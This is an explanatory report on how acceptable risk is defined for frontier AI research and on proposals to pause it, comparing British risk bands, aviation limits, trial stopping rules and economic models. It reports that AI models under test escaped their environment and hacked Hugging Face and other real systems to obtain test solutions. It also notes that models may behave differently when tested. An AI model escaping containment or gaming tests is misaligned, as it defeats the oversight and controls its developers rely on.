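# Acceptable risk in frontier AI research, and researchers' views on pausing AGI development

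## What do frontier AI, AGI, an acceptable risk and a pause mean?

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, together with the work of building it. A few large companies do most of that work, and researchers disagree about how much danger it may create and whether some of it should stop. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, put a version of the question to its community. For a report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025) collected answers from 475 people, two-thirds of them academics. Respondents chose between designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" and pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, directly. The first option won by 77% to 23%, according to O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

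Almost anyone could pick that first option, because it leaves "acceptable" undefined. The wording gives no probability of harm, no list of the harms that count and no indication of who decides. Someone who would tolerate a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe in exchange for curing major diseases could choose it, and so could someone who would tolerate no such chance. The two options also don't exclude each other, since a person may believe that AGI, built carefully, has an acceptable profile. AAAI's summary of the answers, which appears in Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, describes "a cautious yet forward-moving approach" that favors safety, ethical governance and gradual innovation. That description is too general to help a company decide whether to start a particular project.

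A risk-benefit standard is a stated rule for deciding whether an activity's expected benefits justify its risks. It might include a risk threshold, which limits the probability and severity of harm, for example to one death per million people a year. Or it might use a capability threshold, a level of AI ability that triggers extra safeguards or a stop, without anyone first estimating a probability. Whoever writes the standard also has to choose a baseline for measuring risk. A company that expects its rivals to build the same system anyway may count only the marginal risk, which is the risk its own work adds and can be far smaller than the total.

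### AGI and superintelligence

Most definitions of AGI describe AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, but they differ on which tasks count and how well the AI must do them. METR's *AGI*, a briefing by an independent organization that tests AI models, collects several definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale from "emerging" AGI, on a par with an unskilled person, to "superhuman". Others set an economic threshold, such as $100 billion in profits. METR uses the term only for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that last months. Superintelligence refers to more advanced AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks.

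Any rule about "AGI research" depends heavily on how AGI is defined. On the DeepMind scale, the chatbots of 2023 already counted as emerging AGI. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarizes an argument that existing language models qualify, because people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. METR's definition sets a far higher bar. As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They write most of the code at leading AI companies and have proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. METR (November 2026), in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to ...", found that the best public models succeed half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That is well short of months, though the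 figure is doubling about every 3.6 months.

Some policy specialists would rather drop the term "AGI" and name the specific abilities that worry them. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that this view was common at a September 2025 meeting of about 80 officials, academics and industry experts in the US Capitol. One speaker defined AGI as a system able to "automate the process of automation" by greatly speeding up AI research. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, helped to fund the event, so the guest list may have leaned toward people worried about AI's risks. Naming specific abilities is still more practical, because regulators can't test for AGI until people agree on what it is, but they can test whether a model does a particular kind of research.

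### From basic research to public release

A rule could apply at any of four stages of AI development. First, basic research, often in universities, produces new methods before any powerful new system exists. Then a company trains a large model by running enormous amounts of data through a neural network on thousands of specialized chips. After training, staff test the model and may use it inside the company to write code or run experiments. Finally, the company releases the model to the public through an app, a paid service or files that anyone can download.

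Rules that apply only when a model is released can come too late. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models, one of them unreleased, could exploit software flaws, and had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test. The models got out of the closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the models were trying to obtain the solution to the test. Because the safeguards had been reduced, the episode is weak evidence of how a finished product would behave. But the intrusion was real, and no rule about releasing models would have prevented it.

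According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Meta and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in the following weeks that their own models had also hacked real-world systems during pre-release testing.

### The harms and benefits at stake

Arguments about AI risk mix several kinds of harm. Misuse is harm that people do on purpose, for instance when a terrorist group gets expert help with a biological weapon or a criminal automates hacking. Accidents are unintended failures, such as a confident but wrong diagnosis. Loss of control occurs when AI systems pursue goals their operators did not choose and nobody can reliably correct the systems or shut them down. Participants at the Capitol meeting warned that such a failure might look more like a long pattern of behavior that is hard to notice or reverse than like a single error. Social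 disruption includes mass unemployment, widespread false information and the concentration of power in a few companies or states.

Researchers don't agree on which of these matters most. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 researchers for their single biggest worry about AI. About 11% of those who answered named malicious use, 10% incorrect or inappropriate use, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. Another 4% named alignment and control, the problem of keeping AI in line with human values and under human direction, and 3% named existential risk, such as human extinction. Two people who both want an acceptable risk-benefit profile may therefore have different risks in mind. The survey predates the break-ins of 2026. Because people could give only one answer, it also doesn't show how many others take extinction seriously as a lesser concern.

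The hoped-for benefits are just as varied. METR lists medical research, education, energy technology and scientific innovation among the areas where a large supply of cheap intellectual labor could help. It could also raise economic growth, although the effect on wages and employment is contested. Some gains are already here. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that one of the company's models found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software systems within weeks, which gives defenders a chance to fix them. An attacker could use the same skill to break in. The Federation of American Scientists notes a similar problem in drug discovery, where methods that help chemists design a treatment can also help someone design a poison. A regulator can't simply allow the useful abilities and ban the dangerous ones, because they are often the same.

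### Automated AI research

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers, such as writing code, running experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to try next. It becomes recursive self-improvement when the results improve the next system, which can then do the research even better. The idea dates back at least to 1965, when I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence, as *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts.

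*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of self-improvement. In bounded self-refinement, a system gets better at passing a fixed outside test, such as whether a program runs correctly. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the test, so no outside standard defines "better". Nearly all of the 1,250 papers surveyed describe the bounded kind, usually with people auditing the results. The papers may lag behind practice, though, because outsiders see only what the leading companies choose to publish.

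Anthropic's publications suggest that much of the work is already automated. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In an experiment published in April, Claude-based agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best performance. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

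People are still better than AI models at choosing a research direction. Anthropic took research sessions in which a human had gone in the wrong direction and asked its models what they would have done at that point. Its best model made a better suggestion than the human's choice 64% of the time. In a separate set of cases where the human had chosen well, the models improved on that choice only about 20% of the time.

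Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its models look powerful, and the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick saw "some marketing" in the essay alongside sincere belief. But outside measurements support the claim that progress has sped up. METR used internal company data in "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026" (November 2026) to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research. Readers can't check all of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, also finds acceleration in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers. Progress on other kinds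 of work may not have sped up as much.

This is why speed became the central dispute of 2026. If AI shortens the time between one generation of models and the next, people have less time to test each one, and legislatures and treaty negotiators do not get any faster. Human review limits the pace somewhat, since Anthropic's engineers already produce code faster than colleagues can review it, and AI agents can also do safety research. Nobody knows whether these effects will be enough. By late July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), leading developers increasingly thought that a slowdown might become necessary and that no company could slow down alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each company might prefer that all of them slow down, yet each loses ground if it goes first.

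### Halt, pause, slowdown, pacing and governed progress

People often use "pause" for any of these proposals, which hides large differences between them.

| Term | What changes | For whom | For how long | Typical trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | A line of research stops | Usually all developers | No end date; until a stated condition is met | A judgment that the work is too dangerous to continue |
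| Pause | Some work stops temporarily, such as training or a release | One company or many | A fixed period, or until a condition is met | An agreed date, a test result or an accident |
| Slowdown | Work continues at a deliberately lower speed | One company or many | As long as the limit stays in force | Safety work falls behind |
| Pacing | Developers deliberately control the speed of the whole frontier | All leading developers, across countries | Adjustable | Automated research outruns people's ability to understand or control the systems |
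| Governed progress | Work continues under safety rules; a particular project may have to stop | Every developer under the rules | Permanent, with revisions | A project breaks a rule or crosses a threshold |

A halt and a pause can both last until some condition is met. The main difference is that people expect a pause to end, while a halt may never end if nobody meets the condition. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories of an October 2025 statement asked for a halt to superintelligence, with no end date, until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a 2023 open letter, asked for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. A single company can also pause by itself. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped some model work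 and delayed its Astra model, which is now public.

Support for a pause can depend on what would trigger it. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70% of AAAI respondents opposed "pausing" research until safety mechanisms are in place (a halt, in the table's terms). *Coordinated Pausing*, which proposes that developers stop when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought AGI companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The second group was small and may have already held stronger views on safety, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the wording alone. Still, a person can consistently oppose a general halt and want a company to stop when its own tests reveal danger.

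Pacing is the newest of the terms. Well over a thousand employees of AI companies adopted it in July 2026 in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate stop. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the aim as being able to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary".

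Pacing can also be combined with governed progress. In a September 2026 letter, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI safety urged the leading companies to pace development together (New York State Assembly, 2026). The sponsors had already written binding rules for these companies, and they now thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

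## How do other dangerous fields decide what risk is acceptable?

AAAI's question left "acceptable" undefined, but some regulators outside AI have defined it numerically since the 1960s. They limit how often a factory, a reactor or an airliner may kill people. Research is harder to regulate this way, because its purpose is to find out what nobody yet knows. Committees therefore judge research projects one at a time, and a few times scientists or governments have stopped a whole line of work while they wrote rules for it.

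### The British bands of risk

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, sorts risks into three bands in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The top band contains unacceptable risks, which HSE would normally rule out whatever their benefits. The bottom band contains broadly acceptable risks, which resemble those people regard as trivial in daily life. The middle band contains tolerable risks. People put up with these for benefits such as jobs or electricity, but expect them to be properly assessed, kept low and reviewed periodically.

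For fatal risks, the boundaries are yearly probabilities of death for one person. A worker's risk becomes unacceptable above about 1 in 1,000. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who must bear a risk for the benefit of society. Below 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable for both groups. For comparison, HSE puts the background risk of death at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime.

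The upper limits seldom decide a case. In 1999–2000 about 1 in 14,600 British workers in mining and quarrying died on the job, and about 1 in 21,400 in construction, so even dangerous industries were far below the limits. Public concern often matters more. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began to license the companies that run such activities, although deaths had been rare. HSE calls its numbers guidelines and expects people to apply them with common sense.

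Risks inside the tolerable band must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under the legal test, which comes from the 1949 judgment *Edwards v National Coal Board*, an employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly justified.

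Most cases fall in between. Suppose a £150,000 valve lowers the chance of that explosion by 1 in 2,000 over the life of the plant. On average it saves 0.075 lives, worth £75,000 at the £1 million per prevented death that HSE used in 2001. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the valve. Under ALARP the owner would probably have to install it, because a cost of twice the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate for so large a hazard. HSE has no formula for what counts as grossly disproportionate, but it expects owners to spend more relative to the benefit when the initial risk is larger.

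Most industries don't need this argument because companies can follow established good practice. When a new technology has none, HSE expects the company to borrow what practice it can and to weigh any further measures from first principles. Where the science is uncertain, the agency works from credible scenarios, including the worst possible one, and asks for stricter controls if the harm could be irreversible or affect future generations. If nobody can find a control they trust, it considers a ban. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, in 1967 for this reason.

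### Nuclear power and aviation

HSE first developed its bands for nuclear power stations. Regulators then applied the approach to other British industries, according to ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, though not always with the same limits.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead set its safety goals relative to the dangers people already face. The first goal is that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the average risk of prompt death that people living near a plant face from all other accidents. A second goal applies the same percentage to cancer deaths. If ordinary accidents kill 1 in 2,000 people a year, the first goal allows 1 in 2 million. The policy statement "was not a regulation", but it influenced decisions such as when to require upgrades at existing plants. One weakness of a relative goal is that it loosens if everyday life becomes more dangerous.

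Civil aviation appears to set the strictest numerical limit. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for makers of large airliners, covers failures of an aircraft's systems. It defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Each such failure should have an average probability on the order of 1 in a billion per flight hour, or less. A milder failure, such as one that kills or seriously injures a small number of passengers, may have a probability on the order of 1 in 10 million per flight hour.

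The figure of 1 in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British officials estimated that airliners had roughly one severe accident per million flight hours. They attributed about a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems, which gave a target of 1 in 10 million per flight hour. Later they assumed that an airliner had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the target equally among them, which allowed each a risk of 1 in a billion. A passenger who flew 100 hours a year would face a combined yearly risk of at most about 1 in 100,000 from these failures. The figure rests on accident data and two round guesses, but the FAA has kept it because airliners designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

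Even so, meeting the number is not enough. The FAA normally doesn't allow a design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A manufacturer can't rely on a calculation of 1 in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA also applies its figures only to "statistically controllable" hazards. It could not work out a probability for failures of evacuation equipment, because emergencies vary too much, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. For complex software, it looks at how the manufacturer developed and checked the system. AI companies' capability thresholds are more like these substitutes than like the number.

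### Why large disasters face stricter limits

A limit on each person's risk does not distinguish between scattered deaths and a single disaster. If 1,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of death a year, that could mean one death every century on average, or an explosion that kills all 1,000 once every 100,000 years on average. To separate these cases, regulators draw an FN-curve, which plots the frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people against N. They can add a limit line to the graph and treat anything above it as intolerable.

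Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site intolerable if analysts expect one more often than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from a study of installations at Canvey Island on the Thames and reflects a political judgment about their risk. Parliament discussed the reports on that risk, and ministers decided that it was only just tolerable after improvements.

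The steeper the line, the stricter the limit on larger disasters. If the limit is F = C/N<sup>a</sup>, the Canvey Island point fixes C, and the exponent *a* sets how fast the permitted frequency F falls as the number of deaths N rises.

| Deaths in one accident | Limit if *a* = 1 | Limit if *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 5,000 years |
| 500 or more | Once in 50,000 years | Once in 500,000 years |
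| 5,000 or more | Once in 500,000 years | Once in 50 million years |

With an exponent of 1, a disaster ten times as large must be ten times rarer, so the average number of deaths per year stays about the same. With an exponent of 2, which Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites have used, it must be 100 times rarer. People who favor an exponent of 2 argue that a very large accident does extra damage, because it can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a community that might otherwise recover. Their opponents reply that each death matters equally, and that money spent on preventing a rare disaster could save more lives elsewhere. The argument about extra damage would be much stronger for an accident that left no survivors to rebuild.

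### Trials on people

Reviewers of medical experiments have no numerical limit on acceptable risk. The modern rules date from the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which American judges set out in their verdict on Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. The code required voluntary consent and a level of risk that never exceeded the humanitarian importance of the problem the experiment was meant to solve.

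Current US federal rules require an institutional review board to approve a study before it starts. The board is a committee that includes at least one person from outside the institution. It checks that the researchers have minimized the risks through sound design, then decides whether the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study could produce. Participants must understand what they are agreeing to and can leave at any time. A new drug usually goes first to a few dozen people, then to hundreds and then to thousands, so that an early mistake harms fewer people.

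Large trials also have stopping rules, which an independent committee applies as results come in. The committee sets the rules in advance because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If it checks the data five times, each at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of seeming to find a difference that does not exist rises to about 14%. Committees usually allow for this by requiring stronger evidence to stop a trial early.

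The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why such rules matter. In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, expecting them to save lives. In 1989 the monitors stopped the part of the trial that tested two of these drugs. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. Without a comparison group and someone authorized to stop the trial, the harm could have stayed hidden among the deaths doctors expected anyway.

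Critics say review boards are slow and inconsistent, and many boards belong to the institution whose research they judge. Under US rules, boards are also not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. A board that followed this rule could protect the volunteers in an AI experiment without considering the people the resulting system might later affect.

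### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the work. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter that asked researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and on experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses.

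The pause was voluntary, and researchers appear to have respected it. It helped that few laboratories could do the experiments, no company yet depended on them, and the letter proposed a meeting to decide what should come next.

That meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California, with about 150 participants, most of them scientists. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the containment matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few of the most dangerous experiments would remain off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made this approach a condition of its funding, then relaxed its guidelines over the following years as the work continued without an outbreak. Human insulin made by engineered bacteria reached the market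 in 1982. The guidelines are still in force, although NIH (2026) has proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards and reduces the administrative burden on low-risk research.

Some biologists, including James Watson, later said the fears had been exaggerated and had delayed useful research. Others objected that the scientists had written their own rules with almost no public involvement, and had left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium while a panel of residents examined the question. The good safety record does not settle the argument, because the containment may have worked or the danger may have been small from the start.

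### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. The public learned in 2011 that two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The work could help health officials recognize dangerous strains in nature, but an escaped virus could start a pandemic. In October 2014, after safety lapses with anthrax and other pathogens at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily, and NIH later exempted some projects.

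During the pause, NIH commissioned a risk-benefit assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy. The 2016 report ran to more than 1,000 pages but gave no overall probability of a pandemic because records of laboratory accidents were too sparse. Gryphon instead compared altered viruses with natural ones and concluded that only a small share of the experiments would substantially increase the risk.

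Earlier attempts to estimate the absolute risk had not produced an agreed figure. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby used past laboratory infections to estimate that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, took his own laboratory's precautions into account and estimated less than one accident in billions of years. The two sides disagreed about which past accidents were relevant and how much to trust the precautions.

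The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review of funding proposals for research that might create more dangerous pandemic viruses. Critics objected that the reviewers worked largely in secret and saw only a handful of projects. A broader policy, issued in 2024, was due to take effect in May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered a new policy and a suspension of federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the notices the agency issued in May and June 2025 to carry out the order.

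NIH's director described the new rules, released in July 2026, as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research (NIH, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for work that both has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or the revival of an extinct pathogen, and could cause serious harm to society. Borderline proposals need a full risk-benefit assessment and then go to an independent national body. If a funded project unexpectedly falls under the ban, the lead scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

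The policy sets no numerical threshold. A project "has the potential" for a bad outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that vague wording will complicate the rules. One of them, Lipsitch, warns that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese-language article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The immunologist Gigi Gronvall sees the policy as an attempt to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

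The 2025 suspension partly supports the second complaint. 虎嗅网 reports that about half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Specialists also told Infection Control Today, in *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak. On the other hand, the ban leaves a large gap because it does not stop privately funded work, which the U.S. Government says would take further legislation to restrict.

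The two earlier pauses ended with rules that allowed most work to continue. The 2025 suspension lasts until agencies have issued guidance and set up the new reviews, which is a looser condition for ending it.

### Applying the British limit to extinction

A large survey of AI researchers found a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Suppose that estimate is right and the risk is spread evenly over 20 years, a period assumed for this example. The risk would then be 0.25%, or 1 in 400, a year. Because extinction would kill everyone, each person would face that same risk of death. That yearly risk is 25 times the British limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public, and it also exceeds the limit for workers.

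| Chance of extinction over 20 years | Each person's yearly risk | Position in the British bands |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 400 | Unacceptable, 25 times the public limit |
| 1% | 1 in 2,000 | Unacceptable, 5 times the limit |
| 0.2% | 1 in 10,000 | At the limit |
| 0.002% | 1 in 1 million | At the edge of broadly acceptable |

The result depends most on the 5%, which is a summary of opinions, not a measured frequency. Someone who believes the chance is 0.1% gets 1 in 20,000 a year, which is inside the tolerable band, where developers would still have to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. The period matters less, since a 5% chance spread over 100 years is 1 in 2,000 a year, still five times the limit. The calculation also uses the total risk, so a company that counts only the risk it adds, and puts that at a tenth of the total, gets 1 in 4,000 a year.

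A limit on individual risk is arguably too lenient for extinction, because it treats extinction as no worse than eight billion separate deaths. If the FN line with an exponent of 1 were extended to eight billion deaths, it would permit such an event once in 800 billion years. HSE intended its criterion for major industrial sites, and nobody could verify a frequency that low. Still, a regulator who took large disasters more seriously than scattered deaths would set a limit far below 1 in 10,000.

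### What does not carry over to AI

The officials who certified Concorde began with an accident rate. Frontier AI has no record of catastrophes from which to calculate such a rate, and smaller incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in are a poor substitute. HSE warns that too small a sample can mislead, and advises analysts to question whether past accident rates still hold when technology changes, which in AI happens within months.

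AI researchers also have no agreed accident model, so there is no accepted list of the steps that lead from a trained model to a catastrophe. An aircraft engineer can list the failures that would have to coincide, estimate the probability of each and, if they are independent, multiply the probabilities. Multiplying would be unreliable for AI even with such a list, because copies of one model share the same flaws. If one copy monitors another, both may fail together.

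Safety engineers also usually assume that the hazard does not respond to their precautions. A valve, for example, works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. But an AI model may recognize a test and behave differently in it, or find a way around a barrier, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. Viruses also adapt, but they do so without understanding the precautions taken against them.

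Finally, the fields differ in how much say people have over the risks they face. A patient can refuse to join a trial, and a miner gets paid for taking a risk. The residents of Canvey Island did not choose the plants nearby, but they could vote for the Parliament that discussed those plants. Most of the people an AI catastrophe might kill live in countries with no frontier developer, and they cannot vote for the governments that could stop these developers.

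## How much catastrophic risk could the benefits of AI justify?

British regulators normally rule out the largest risks whatever the benefits. Economists and philosophers who study AI have mostly instead estimated how good the world would be if advanced AI succeeded, then worked out how large a chance of extinction that world would be worth. Their answers range from under 1% to 97%. Most of the spread comes from assumptions about how much people value extra wealth and extra years of life, and very little from evidence about AI.

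### Building now or never

Give extinction a value of 0. Let V0 be the value of carrying on without advanced AI, and V1 the value of a world in which AI succeeds. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, building AI has an expected value of (1 − *p*) × V1. When the only alternative is never to build it, going ahead is worth it if that figure exceeds V0, which means:

*p* < 1 − V0/V1

If success would make the future 50% better, V1 is 1.5 times V0 and the cutoff is 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. If success would make the future only 5% better, the cutoff is about 5%. If it would make the future ten times as good, the cutoff is a 90% chance of extinction.

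That last result looks absurd to most people, partly because "ten times as good" is hard to imagine. Ten times as much money does not make a life ten times as good. The baseline, V0, also needs care because it includes both the wars and pandemics that could happen without advanced AI and the growth and medical progress people could expect anyway.

### The option of waiting

Developers could also build the system later, when it might be safer. Suppose a year's delay costs a share *c* of the benefit, because some people die or stay poor in the meantime. Waiting pays when:

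(1 − *p* after waiting) × (1 − *c*) > 1 − *p* now

If the risk is 10% and a one-year delay loses 1% of the benefit, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of avoiding catastrophe afterwards is above 0.90 divided by 0.99, or about 0.909. The risk must therefore fall below 9.1%, a reduction of about 0.9 percentage points over the year.

If the risk of catastrophe is 50%, a one-year delay is justified if it lowers that risk by half a percentage point, or a hundredth of the total. If the risk is 1%, the delay would have to eliminate it. High risk therefore favors delay, provided the delay makes AI safer, which people dispute.

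Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Some of them may run AI companies, and they could accept more risk than other people would, even if everyone agrees on the value of *p*.

### Economic growth against extinction

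In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones quantified this trade-off. In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the US over the past 150 years. Each year of using AI also carries a fixed chance of extinction, and society chooses how many years to use it.

Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times what that person consumes in a year. At an extinction risk of 1% a year, the expected loss of life from another year of AI is worth 6% of annual consumption, while growth adds 10%, so AI is worth starting. At 2% a year, the loss is 12%, and society should not start. Jones calls both risk rates "completely made up", but the decision depends on the difference between them, which nobody can currently measure.

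When society should stop running the AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a parameter called gamma (γ). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society would then run the AI for 40 years at the 1% annual risk, become 55 times richer and accept a 33% total chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds less than the one before. Society would then stop after four and a half years, become 57% richer and accept a 4% total chance of extinction.

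In Jones's second model, the only risk comes when people adopt the AI. Its cutoff has the same form as 1 − V0/V1. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption | AI brings 10% growth and doubles life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
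| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The 7.1% figure for unlimited consumption seems strangely low. It follows from a ceiling on well-being when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, an average American today scores 6 on Jones's scale and the ceiling is 7, so even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 1 − 6/7, or 14%. Ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, which leaves 7%. Jones finds γ of 1 or less unappealing, because infinite consumption would then justify any risk short of certain extinction.

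This ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives, because the benefit and the danger are both measured in years of life. If AI halved the death rate, the cutoff with γ at 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%. The economic case for taking large risks therefore depends mostly on medical gains. On these assumptions, someone who expects AI to bring cheaper goods and faster software, but not much longer lives, should accept a risk of a few percent at most.

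The 10% growth rate is also generous. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the feedback from AI into AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it was getting stronger. The paper also warns that AI could improve quickly at AI research without improving as much at other economically valuable work. In that case the danger might arrive well before the benefits.

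Small technical details can change the answers too. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, extended Jones's model to let society pause. A correction in August 2025 reported a coding error in the results on pauses. With new code, some pause was best in certain cases. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that if people care less about the future than the present, early gains can outweigh even certain extinction later.

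Society can accept some risk from AI and still pay to reduce it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that AI will be built and asked how much society should pay to make it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head.

How much to spend on safety depends on how much the money reduces the risk. Jones assumed that safety spending could remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. Under those assumptions, the best level of spending was 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. When he varied the assumptions across 10 million simulations, the best level averaged 8.1%, although it was zero in a third of them because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. These estimates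 don't count future generations. The same economic reasoning that can justify accepting a risk of several percent also implies that going ahead without a very large safety effort would usually be a mistake.

### Bostrom's argument for people alive today

Longer life is central to the best-known recent argument for accepting a high risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have dangerous surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, so refusing the operation is not safe either. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. His argument surprised many readers because his earlier work had helped persuade people that preventing extinction should be a global priority.

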